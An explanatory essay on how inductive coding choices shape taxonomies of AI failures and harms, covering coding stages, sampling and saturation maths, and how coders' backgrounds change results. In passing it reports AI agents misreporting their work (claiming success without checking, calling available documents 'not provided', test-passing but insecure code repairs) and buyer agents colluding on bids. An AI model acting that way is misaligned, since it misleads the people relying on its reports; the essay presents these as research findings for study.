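# How inductive coding choices shape failure and harm taxonomies for AI systems

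## What inductive coding is and how it produces a taxonomy

Inductive coding is a way of deriving categories from records. A reader goes through the records, attaches a short label (a code) to each thing of interest without working from a preset list, and then groups the codes into categories with names and definitions. Sociologists developed the method in the 1960s to study people, mostly from interviews and field notes. AI researchers now use it to study AI systems, usually to produce a taxonomy, which is a list of the ways these systems go wrong or the kinds of harm they do.

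Developers want a taxonomy because a score doesn't explain why a system failed. An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, usually gets a score at the end. Developers can use these scores to rank systems, but not to work out what to fix. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on 100 scientific research tasks. The average run took 92 steps, and the mistake that made it fail could be at any of them. Someone has to read the runs to find these mistakes, and after a few dozen runs, that reader needs names for the ones that recur.

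Researchers most often code traces, which are full records of what an agent did, said and received during one task. They also code reports of incidents caused by deployed systems, interviews with people who build or use AI, posts on forums and bug trackers, and the findings of earlier papers. All of this material is qualitative, so a coder (the person or language model that attaches the codes) has to interpret it before anything can be counted.

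The rest of this section uses an example from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which an assistant looks up a product with a tool and then reports 11 available T-shirt options, a number that the tool's response contradicts. A failure taxonomy lists ways in which an AI system goes wrong at its task, so it would classify the miscount itself. A harm taxonomy lists kinds of damage to people, groups or society, so it would classify any resulting harm to the customer, such as a bad order or lost money. The miscount may also have caused no harm. Conversely, an agent can contribute to harm while doing its task well, as when it writes a convincing fraudulent email on request. Some cases are harder to classify. The code repairs in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) pass their tests but leave the software insecure, so they have not failed by the tests' standard and may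 not have harmed anyone yet.

### From one failed run to a taxonomy

**Choosing records.** Someone first has to decide that the T-shirt run is worth reading. To study runs like it, Barke and colleagues ran 115 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated shoppers, and analysed the 39 that failed. If the miscount had not affected the outcome, the run would have passed and no coder would have seen the error. Sampling only failures would also exclude the insecure repairs in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, because they passed their tests.

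In **open coding**, the coder breaks the record into incidents and names each one. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give the example of a patient who spreads out the morning's activities, resting between shaving and bathing. The researcher labels this "pacing" and reuses the label for similar incidents. For each failure in a trace, Barke and colleagues noted the step number, a short concrete description and a reason. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process with language models in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. They require a code of two to five words, the steps it covers and a verbatim quotation as evidence.

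For the same step in the T-shirt run, one coder might write "miscounts items in tool output", another "states number without checking", and a third "misinforms customer about stock". All three codes are true, but each makes the step likely to end up in a different category later.

In **axial coding**, the coder then links codes to one another and groups them. Corbin and Strauss put "pacing", "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" under a heading about keeping an illness under control, but they insist that a heading alone does not make a category. The researcher also has to work out the conditions and context in which the phenomenon occurs, the actions involved and the consequences. Researchers who study AI tend to turn this into a grid. Fei and colleagues sort 45 failure patterns by the stage of research at which a failure appears and by its underlying cause. *When Passing Tests Hides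 Vulnerabilities* uses four dimensions, which are the type of failure, the role of the agent that caused it, the stage at which it entered and its location in the code.

A category's meaning depends largely on which codes are grouped together. Grouping the miscount with "misreads error message" produces a category about reading tool output, while grouping it with "submits without running tests" produces one about verification.

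In **selective coding**, the coder picks one core category and arranges the others around it. Fei and colleagues trace their 45 patterns to a single deficit, the lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents do not check their output against what they found and revise it. On that account, the T-shirt error comes from a missing check, and the bad counting is incidental. Other AI studies use the term more loosely or skip the step. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, selective coding means that the first author reviewed and refined the earlier codes. Barke and colleagues stop at nine categories, with no core category, which is reasonable if the aim is to debug agents rather than explain them.

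**Writing the codebook.** The codebook is the current list of codes or categories, with the definitions that coders apply. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) writes this as $C = \{(c_i, d_i) \mid i = 1, \dots, N\}$, a set of $N$ codes $c_i$, each with its definition $d_i$. Two definitions can fit the same error. In Barke and colleagues' codebook, the miscount fits Misinterpretation of Tool Output, which covers an agent that reasons wrongly about what a tool returned. Read literally, the definition of Invention of New Information fits too, because it covers an agent that introduces or alters information without support in any input or tool output, and nothing in the tool's response supports the number 11. To settle such cases, the codebook attaches a few yes/no questions to each category, and the decisive step in a run gets exactly one label.

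To test the categories, several coders then label the same traces separately and compare results, usually with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Barke and colleagues had three coders label 30 traces and got an average kappa of 0.89. Fei and colleagues needed five rounds on 50 traces to reach 0.85, and they added, merged and clarified categories between rounds, so testing also helped shape the taxonomy. Barke and colleagues also froze their definitions and applied them to 45 traces from other research groups' collections, none of which had shaped the categories. This is better evidence that the categories apply to new data than agreement on familiar traces would be. However, the nine categories include no residual category (an "other" for cases that fit nothing), so a loose fit is hard to see in the counts.

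**Applying the codebook at scale.** Reading traces is slow (the 170 in *AgentRx* took 62.5 hours of human work), so researchers hand the finished codebook to an LLM judge, a large language model that assigns the labels. Fei and colleagues had one label all 800 of their runs after comparing it with human coders on 50. A judge that could open the agent's files and run its code reached a kappa of 0.75 with the humans on individual patterns, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript, in one pass. In the T-shirt case, Barke and colleagues' software counts the options in the tool's response again, flags the mismatch and passes it to a judge. The judge then looks for the decisive failure in the run and picks a category for it.

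### Inductive, deductive and mixed coding

By that last stage the coding is deductive, because it applies an existing list to data. Many studies do only this kind of coding. A popular list is MAST, a set of 14 failure modes that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built from traces of systems in which several language models work together. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST's categories and definitions to describe errors in new traces. Reusing a list makes results comparable across studies, but a new kind of failure may not fit it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three case studies with MAST, and two of them fit. The third, in which the push for consensus anchored the agents at a midpoint, "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry". The nearest mode is about agents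 that settle on different interpretations of the same target, which is a poor match because the problem in this case was too much agreement.

The case for starting from one's own traces rests more on experience than on experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading each trace from the first request to the final state, taking open notes, and only then clustering the notes into five to ten themes. It reports that an early taxonomy for the author's own experiments left out the failures that dominated the traces. It also acknowledges that no controlled result shows the procedure improves an agent, and that the usual advice to begin with at least a hundred traces is not based on measurement.

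In mixed coding, which methodologists call abductive, the coder starts with provisional categories. Whenever they explain a case badly, the coder looks for a better explanation and revises the categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) explicitly combines two sources, taking one set of failures from published papers and another from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

Much work labelled inductive is mixed too. The experts who coded for Fei and colleagues had no predefined checklist, but one of the taxonomy's two axes consists of the six stages every agent in the study had to work through: ideation, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and review. That axis came from the task design, though the failures may have come from the data.

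### Two traditions behind the practice

Most AI studies of this kind invoke grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in a 1967 book. They argued that categories should emerge from data and not from the researcher's prior theory. Analysis begins with the first interview and guides the choice of the next. Corbin and Strauss say a concept belongs in the analysis only if it appears repeatedly or is absent where one would expect it. The researcher stops at saturation, the point at which more data adds nothing. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, distinguish four meanings of that word. Glaser and Strauss meant that the researcher has stopped learning about the properties of a category. AI researchers more often mean that no new codes have appeared, which is easier to check and less demanding.

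Strauss and Juliet Corbin codified open, axial and selective coding in a 1990 textbook that divided the founders of grounded theory. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts that Glaser replied in 1992 with a volume subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing* and treated the new procedure as a different method. An AI paper that claims to use grounded theory and lists those three stages is therefore following the version that one founder rejected, and often only part of it. Corbin and Strauss write that gathering much of the data before analysing any "violates the foundations of this method", because the researcher is supposed to use early categories to decide what to look at next. Fei and colleagues ran every task on every system, so the experimental design determined the 800 runs and the emerging categories played no part. That is sensible for comparing agents, but it is also the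 situation Corbin and Strauss had in mind when they complained of researchers who claim the approach and use only some of its procedures.

In reflexive thematic analysis, coders make themes from the data, shaped by their own training and concerns, rather than finding them already there. Honest researchers therefore say who made the themes and why. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published the method in 2006 and wanted it to have "researcher subjectivity understood as a resource" (quoted in Morriss, 2024, *Themes do not emerge*). In the Social Research Association's *Thematic analysis*, the developers of the approach conclude that fixed codebooks, multiple independent coders and consensus on themes "simply don't make sense" on this view. Braun and Clarke later added "reflexive" to the name, partly to separate their approach from others called "thematic analysis".

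A software engineer reading the T-shirt run might see a parsing error, while a consumer lawyer might see a false statement to a buyer. A team that wants agreement will discuss the difference and refine the definition until both give the same label. A reflexive analyst would keep the lawyer's reading as a finding and report that a lawyer made it. A fixed codebook is hard to avoid when an LLM judge must apply the taxonomy to hundreds of traces, which is probably why AI researchers have taken so little from Braun and Clarke. Their objection still applies, because three engineers can agree almost perfectly and all miss the same problem.

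### Where two careful teams can part ways

None of this is specific to AI. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe an ideal classification as one with consistent principles of sorting, categories that never overlap and a place for everything, and report that no working system they had looked at met these requirements. Their main case, the International Classification of Diseases, includes only diseases that are statistically significant, so a rare enough disease has no entry. Each category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they call inescapable and dangerous, but not bad in itself. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, likewise hold that nobody can define a "correct" taxonomy, and offer a procedure for building a useful one. The builder first states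 what the taxonomy is for, because buyers who care about processing power and buyers who care about everyday use need different taxonomies of the same computers. The builder then sets conditions for stopping and works in rounds, each of which starts from either cases or concepts. Nickerson and colleagues accept that different stopping conditions can produce different taxonomies. Of the 73 taxonomy papers they surveyed in information systems, computer science and business, 30 did not identify how the taxonomy was developed.

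Two teams can therefore work with equal care on the same question and come back with different lists. They can part ways over:

- what counts as a failure or a harm, and who will use the list
- which records to read, and whether successful runs are among them
- when to stop reading
- who codes, with what background, and whether a language model does some of it
- which codes to merge, split, rename or discard on the way to categories (the step known as consolidation)
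- how often a code must occur to survive
- how many coders must report a category before it counts
- whether to settle a disagreement by discussion, by rewriting the definition, or by keeping both readings
- whether a case gets one label or several, and what happens to cases that fit none
- who or what applies the finished list to new cases

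## Which records are read, and when reading stops

Coders can only make categories from what their records contain. However carefully they work, a taxonomy built from news can't have a category for a harm that no journalist reported, nor can one built from fixed bugs have a category for a bug that nobody fixed. Researchers who study AI systems in use often turn to three kinds of public record, each of which leaves out different things: news reports of incidents, the issue trackers where programmers report and fix bugs, and social media.

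### News, bug reports and social media

Several public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft (108 incidents), followed by political manipulation (95). Two incidents involved environmental harm, and one involved job loss.

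The low counts partly follow from what the databases accept. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden", so a harm that builds up over years has no single event to report. A copyright dispute over AI images might be an early sign that artists' work is losing its value, but Li and colleagues avoided coding such long-run effects because they would have had to guess. They also expect the databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few of the problems that companies find in their own testing, which they are not required to publish. People who use AI at work or university without permission also have a reason to hide it.

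News reports can also supply categories that experts leave out. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 articles about AI incidents and classified the responses to the incidents rather than the harms. They started from an existing list of 23 kinds of response, compiled from 13 published frameworks, and added nine more to classify the roughly 6,900 articles that mentioned a response. Seven of the nine belong to four new categories: withdrawing or restricting a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The nine additions accounted for 40% of all the labels assigned. The original list probably had no entry for denying responsibility because frameworks recommend good practice, but companies do deny responsibility and journalists report it. However, news reports don't cover the repairs that companies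 make to their models without telling anyone.

Issue trackers have nearly the opposite bias, because they contain faults that developers managed to repair. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) derived 34 types of fault from 385 faults in 40 popular Python projects for building or running agents. They took the faults from 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests (code changes that maintainers accepted). The largest group, with 155 faults, concerns infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages and poor error handling. Another 86 concern the agent's reasoning and control, but more than half of those are problems in the connection to the language model, such as a wrong model name or a miscounted prompt length.

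Shah and colleagues kept only resolved issues because the fix helps show the cause. They also removed reports that nobody could reproduce. But they warn that agent failures often can't be reproduced, since a language model may respond differently each time. This filter therefore probably removed many of the failures that set agents apart from ordinary software. Of the 145 developers who reviewed the taxonomy, 84% said it broadly matched their experience, but some used free-text answers to describe missing failures, including output that looks correct but is logically wrong, agents that misread each other's messages, and agents that keep calling outside services after solving the task. Keeping only resolved issues may also have excluded cases of bad reasoning by the model, because a maintainer may not be able to fix those with a small code change, as they could a missing file.

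*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about AI harms, and then to build a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. One subcategory, grief over the loss of an AI companion, holds about 8,500 posts, with peaks when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o and when it later retired the model. Another covers exaggerated claims about AI, and many of its posts come from employees whose managers imposed tools that created more work.

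Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from published research into 24 areas. Theirs fully covers 13 of these areas, partly covers 8 and omits 3, including the centralisation of power and the welfare of AI systems. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and people know when they have lost a companion, but few can trace a shift in political power to a particular chatbot. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and found that about 15 were not about AI harms. User frustration is by far the largest category, at 45% of posts, and much of it is routine complaint about products.

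| Harm | 499 news incidents (Li and colleagues) | 575,000 Reddit posts (Rowe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 108 incidents | Shares a subcategory with fraud and scams |
| Job loss | 1 incident | Has a subcategory |
| Addiction and over-reliance | 1 incident each | Share a subcategory |
| Grief over a lost AI companion | No category of its own | Has a subcategory, about 8,500 posts |
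| Environmental damage | 2 incidents | Occasional posts, no category |

Sources can use similar category names for different harms. Among the incidents, 46 of the 69 psychological harms are sexualisation, largely pornographic deepfakes of real people. In the Reddit data, the psychological distress category covers dependence, anxiety, grief and mental health crises, while sexual deepfakes are classed as misleading content.

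### The chance of missing a category

Most sources hold more than anyone can code by hand, so researchers read a sample. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share $p$ of the records and that coders read $n$ of them, chosen at random. Each record lacks the failure with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that the coders never see the failure is

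$$P(\text{never seen}) = (1-p)^n.$$

A random sample of 150 records, the number of traces behind MAST, has about a 22% chance ($0.99^{150}$) of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of records. A sample of 385, as in the study by Shah and colleagues, has about a 15% chance ($0.995^{385}$) of missing a failure that occurs in 0.5% of records. Half a percent of 13,602 is 68 records, so the taxonomy could omit a fault that was reported 68 times. There are usually many rare failures. If there were 20, each in 0.5% of records, a sample of 385 would miss about three on average.

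The number 385 is the usual sample size for estimating a share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence ($1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 \approx 384.2$, rounded up). It suits polling, where the questions are known in advance, better than a search for unknown faults. If a fault occurs in 0.5% of records, a margin of five points is almost uninformative, and a reader needs 598 records for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it occurs in 0.1% of records, the reader needs 2,995.

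Shah and colleagues also sampled each kind of project in proportion to its share of the pool, which gave them 234 faults from frameworks for building agents but only 37 from finished applications. If a fault occurs in one in twenty application records and nowhere else, a sample of 37 has a 15% chance of missing it. The taxonomy is therefore weakest for finished applications, the software ordinary users are most likely to use.

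The formula assumes that coders recognise a failure whenever it appears in a record they read, which is optimistic. If they notice it only half the time, the effective share falls from $p$ to $p/2$, and the 22% above becomes 47%.

It also describes only the pool the coders drew from. If developers never report a certain failure, then $p = 0$ in the issue tracker and the chance of missing it is 1 for every $n$, so reading more of the tracker won't reveal it.

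Even a huge sample is not enough if later steps discard what it contains. A harm that appears in just 0.01% of posts is practically certain to turn up in a sample of 575,000. Rowe and colleagues found posts about some of the MIT areas that their taxonomy lacks, but too few to form a category. Their software had reduced the posts to 43,000 topics, and only the 20,000 most common went to the language model that wrote the categories.

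Grounded theory replaces random sampling with theoretical sampling, in which early categories guide what the coder reads next. After finding one agent that failed to stop, a coder would look for other agents that run without a step limit instead of picking the next issue at random. This can work very well for rare failures. If a targeted search raises the share of records with the failure from 0.5% to 10%, reading 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one case, which is higher than the chance from reading 385 random records.

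A search, however, only helps with failures the coder already has some reason to suspect. Once coders have picked records this way, the formula no longer applies to the original pool, and the number of cases in a category no longer estimates how common that category is. Researchers who want both to find failures and to estimate how common they are can search for cases while building the categories, then draw a fresh random sample to count the cases in each one.

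### What it means when nothing new appears

Researchers often justify stopping by reporting that further records produced no new categories. The same formula shows how much this proves. Let $q$ be the share of records that contain at least one category not yet on the list. If coders read $m$ more records at random, the chance that none of them contains anything new is $(1-q)^m$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper bound:

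$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

A check on DEFT, a taxonomy of failures in AI research agents, used $m = 36$ records, which gives a bound of about 8%. Even if coders find nothing new in 36 records, one record in twelve in the pool could still contain an unlisted failure. That 8% could be one fairly common failure or eight failures at 1% each. To bring the bound below 1%, coders would have to read 299 records and find nothing new.

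The bound also assumes that the coders fixed the number of extra records beforehand. If they instead keep reading until they get 36 uneventful records in a row, they have many chances to get such a run by luck, and the true share could well be higher than the bound.

Many qualitative researchers would say that this calculation misses the point of saturation, which for Glaser and Strauss concerned how well the researcher understands a category. After a dozen varied cases, a coder might understand very well when and why agents report success without checking their work. The coder might still not know whether the unread records contain some quite different failure, and may never have meant to find out.

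Saunders and colleagues are uneasy about how people use the term "saturation". They describe it as "essentially a predictive statement about the unobserved based on the observed" and think this uncertain logic may explain some of the confusion around it. They advise researchers to define saturation to suit the research question and method of analysis, and to stop stretching it to cover everything.

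Some researchers have also tried to fix the sample size before the study begins. In *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, Sim, Saunders and colleagues sort these attempts into rules of thumb, conceptual models, numerical guidelines based on earlier studies, and statistical formulae, of which $(1-p)^n$ is about the simplest. Such a formula assumes that a theme is either in a record or not, and that it occurs with a fixed frequency $p$. This is awkward if the analyst develops the theme while reading, because $p$ is then unavailable until the analysis is nearly over.

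This reply works for a study that aims to explain how a failure happens. It doesn't help someone who claims a list of failures is complete, because that claim is a prediction about unread records, whatever method produced the list. Most AI taxonomies are later used as checklists, so their builders usually need the prediction to be true.

### Testing a finished list on new records

Some builders test whether further records yield new codes. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six systems in which several language models play doctors and discuss a case. A language model proposed codes for 720 logs, and two clinical experts consolidated them into ten failure modes, such as deferring to a senior role or repeating an opening view without going back to the evidence. Two clinical experts then independently annotated 360 other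 logs, marking which of the ten modes were present and using a free-text box for anything new. They reported nothing new, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the list was comprehensive.

By the formula, finding nothing new in 360 records gives an upper bound of 0.8%, a tenth of the bound from 36 records. But this holds only if the two annotators would have noticed an eleventh failure. They had trained on the ten definitions, which the annotation website kept available while they worked. With ten questions to answer about each long log, they had little reason to look for another failure. If they would have reported a new one only one time in four, the bound rises to 3.3%.

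The 360 logs also came from the same pool as the original 720, so they covered the same six systems, two language models and sets of multiple-choice questions. A failure to ask a patient an obvious follow-up question is unlikely to show up when every case is a closed exam question. Zhu and colleagues later audited 14,400 cases with several more models, which could have been a much better test, but their automated auditor checked only for the ten listed modes and could not report any others.

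The rarest of the ten modes occurs in 4.59% of the audited cases, yet 720 random logs would almost certainly have included a distinct failure that occurs in 1% of logs (the chance of missing it is below 0.1%). These systems probably do have rare failures, which the coders either missed or folded into broader categories. The free-text box would not reveal the folding, because an annotator who sees a rare failure can tick the broad category that already contains it.

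Changing the setting is a more demanding test. The agents studied for MAST share a workspace and a goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, gave each agent its own documents, tools and passwords, which the others could not see, and its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Some principals had shared interests and others had opposed ones, like a buyer and a seller. The researchers derived A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure modes, from more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, and looked for the nearest equivalent of each mode in MAST.

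Seven had none. In one of them, an agent declares that a document is unavailable when another agent has it. For instance, an agent working on an antitrust memo wrote that an expert report was "not provided" without ever asking the colleague listed in its directory who had it. In another, two parties file conflicting records of what should be the same deal. In a third, an agent acts on an approval after it has expired or before it takes effect.

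This is not good evidence that Cemri and colleagues stopped reading too early. Two parties can't file conflicting contracts in a system that has only one party, so $p$ was zero for that failure and another thousand traces would not have shown it. The change of setting also altered what counts as a failure. MAST lists withholding information as a failure, which makes sense for teammates. But an agent negotiating for a seller fails if it reveals the lowest price the seller would accept.

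Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate, and in places it looks too neat. They say that three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. But they also describe agents that endlessly ask each other for the same missing material, and they classify this as a failure to integrate other agents' replies. Another coder could easily have classified it as step repetition.

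They coded until saturation and report that the list stabilised, but they do not call it exhaustive. Their first pass used automatic tags, which may have overlooked some failures. One of the seven new modes depended on how they wrote the scenarios. In a simulated car market, some buyers' agents agreed among themselves who would bid, but only when their instructions encouraged collusion. Without those instructions, the taxonomy would probably have had 19 modes.

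## Who does the coding

A coder has to recognise a failure before recording it. Suppose someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks a chatbot for everything that could go wrong outside, and gets a long list. An engineer checking whether the model follows instructions would probably pass the reply, but someone who has lived with agoraphobia would see that it makes the fear worse. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used this request in a test for harms to disabled people, and both people who rated a reply to it judged the reply harmful.

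The effect on a taxonomy can be large. If a coder notices only a share $d$ of the cases, the chance of never seeing a failure in a random sample rises from $(1-p)^n$ to

$$(1-pd)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 5% of traces, a coder who reads 100 traces and notices the failure 80% of the times it occurs has a 2% chance of never recording it. For a coder who notices it 5% of the time, the chance is 78%. Adding a second coder who also notices it 5% of the time lowers that to 61%, assuming their misses are independent, which is unlikely if they have the same training. Adding the coder who notices it 80% of the time instead lowers it to 2%. These detection rates ($d$) are invented, but they show why a second coder's background can matter more than the number of coders.

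A coder's background also affects what they call a problem. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for AI product builders, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar write that engineers catch tool errors and faulty document searches, while product managers catch confusing answers and unmet expectations. If a booking assistant fails, the engineer may write "tool call failed" and the product manager "no appointment made". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes a similar split between domain experts, who used their knowledge of the field to judge answers, and lay users, who focused on the information they needed and how the answer presented it.

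Severity ratings also vary between coders. Kim and colleagues had four annotators, with experience of different disabilities, rate the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. Each annotator's median rating fell between 2 and 4, so a team that kept only problems rated 3 or higher would get a very different list from each of them. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that all four ranked the categories almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). The evidence is stronger that the annotators differed in how harmful they found the prompts overall.

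### Computer scientists coding software failures

Most failure taxonomies come from people who build or study software. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, published in October 2026, describes its coders in unusual detail. The primary annotator, who had two computer science degrees and five years in software engineering, coded 1,593 failures, 397 from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reviewed all of them as a second coder. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. After the team refined the codebook and its rules for borderline cases, kappa between the human and the model was 0.72 for the failures from papers and 0.81 for those from GitHub.

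A second human, with 14 years of experience in computer science, labelled 230 of the failures without seeing the earlier labels, because agreement with a model doesn't show that another person would choose the same ones. On the type of failure, the two people's kappa was 0.72 for papers and 0.65 for GitHub, which is respectable with 65 types to choose from. But on GitHub failures, the first annotator agreed more with DeepSeek than with the second annotator, a fellow computer scientist. The human and DeepSeek comparisons used different samples, which may explain some of the gap. Language models also suggested candidate labels during the coding, which may have drawn the first annotator towards DeepSeek's choices.

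Neither check could reveal a category that computer scientists tend to overlook, because both people had similar training and the second person applied a finished codebook. The team kept a category only if it added "diagnostic or engineering value". This rule is sensible for a list meant to help engineers, but it also determines whose problems the list includes. For example, the taxonomy has a category for an agent that loops all night, but not for the day's work a user loses as a result.

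The people who wrote the records had already chosen what to mention. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those from papers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* warns that these differences may reflect what each group reports rather than how often each failure occurs. That seems likely, since a broken service gives a programmer an error message to paste into a bug report, while a poor plan usually produces no error message.

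### Crowd workers with a preset list

Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, usually receive a fixed list of categories that they cannot add to. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) also gave workers a comment box. The researchers recruited 637 people across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, which came from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Annotators rated each image's harm on a five-point scale, once for themselves and once for other people, and marked whether the image was biased, sexually explicit or violent.

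The 5,372 comments contain much that did not fit these three categories. Fear came up 233 times, nearly half of them about violent images. The next largest group of mentions concerned images that the annotators had not marked as harmful. Some people found distorted faces disturbing, and one mistook a rendering fault for a sign of pain. Others distinguished the image from the prompt, for example when a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. The form asked about the image, so they could say this only in the comment box. Nudity also tended to draw attention away from other concerns, so a count of biased images might miss some that were both sexualised and stereotyped.

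The comments do not represent all 637 people equally. A third of the people wrote none, and the 90 who commented most wrote more than 20 each, at least 35% of the total. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to find moral reasoning in the comments. In a test on posts that humans had already labelled, the model missed more than half of the cases of each kind of moral concern.

Wang and colleagues would keep the structured labels and add to them. They recommend:

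- room for written reasons, at least in a pilot
- a primary and a secondary label, so that a less obvious harm still gets recorded
- separate questions about image distortion and harm
- separate questions about harm to oneself and harm to others
- guidelines with examples of how people from different cultures interpret harm

They did not test whether these changes improve the results. The pilot is probably the most useful for someone building a taxonomy, because comments can still become categories at that stage.

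### How far ratings differ between groups

The same ratings also form a public dataset, DIVE, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, analysed separately. It extends to images the approach of DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations. Wang and colleagues report these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4:

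| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and White annotators is 0.39 points for harm to self and 0.19 for harm to others. If the only question on a form is "is this harmful?", annotators have to decide whose harm to consider, and some of the difference between groups may come from that decision.

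Group membership predicts little about which of two individual raters will score an image higher. Rastogi and colleagues put the chance that a Black rater scores an image higher than a White rater for harm to self at 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The chance is 0.55 for women and men, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups.

Small differences between groups of raters can still change a verdict when only a few people decide. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-person panels, one drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 that the other panel flagged. The gaps would probably be smaller for ordinary material, because the team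 favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

A group that gives more harm ratings overall may still give fewer on a particular image. When one prompt contained the n-word, every Black annotator rated the resulting image safe and everyone else rated it unsafe. Assigning pictures of women to women would not be enough to capture how their ratings differ from men's, because the pattern of ratings differed almost as much after Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images.

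Balancing a panel on one characteristic can hide a disagreement. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, but for Generation Z as a whole the ratio was close to 1. A panel balanced only by age could easily have very few Black raters from Generation Z.

Training raters doesn't remove the problem. Five people trained in safety policy had already rated each image, and by majority vote they missed many biased images that the diverse pool found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not tell whether the policy or the raters' backgrounds caused the misses.

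### Categories that affected people supplied

People who live with a harm can also help write the taxonomy. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft built one from five workshops with over 100 disabled people and from sessions in which testers tried to make models misbehave. They kept a category only if it appeared in model outputs and the disabled contributors found it meaningful, which in effect gave the contributors a veto. The 12 resulting categories include pity and glorification, advice to hide a disability, and "digital strain", meaning output so long or inconsistently formatted that it overloads some readers. General harm taxonomies have broad headings, such as unequal quality of service, that could cover some of these harms, but a coder would have to know what to look for. Two automated toxicity filters flagged only 1% and 2% of the replies that annotators had labelled harmful.

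The contributors' experience mattered again when Kim and colleagues tested 525 model replies. Two annotators judged each reply and disagreed on 143. A fifth rater, who knew how to test models but had no lived experience of disability, reviewed those 143 and judged 57 harmful, which made the overall harm rate 23.6%. The rate would have been 40% if every disputed reply had been counted as harmful and 13% if none had. Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category.

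Disabled people also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement on pity was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.09), which the team attributes to real disagreement within the community. The workshop participants came through a disability employee network, so they probably included few people whom employers had turned away, even though the taxonomy has a category for lost economic opportunities. No one on the team was Deaf. A panel from one country may also not suit another, since *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) found that disabled people in India and the United States explain ableist speech differently.

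*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiled 84 risks from Reddit posts, incident reports and 344 chat logs shared by 11 teenagers and young adults. One theme, chatbots exploiting a young user's stage of development, appeared only in the logs. Three researchers did the coding, so we don't know whether the participants would have used the same names or thought the same risks serious. *YouthSafe* (2025) compared a related taxonomy with the categories of three widely used content filters and found that many of the taxonomy's risks to social development and mental wellbeing had no counterpart in the filters.

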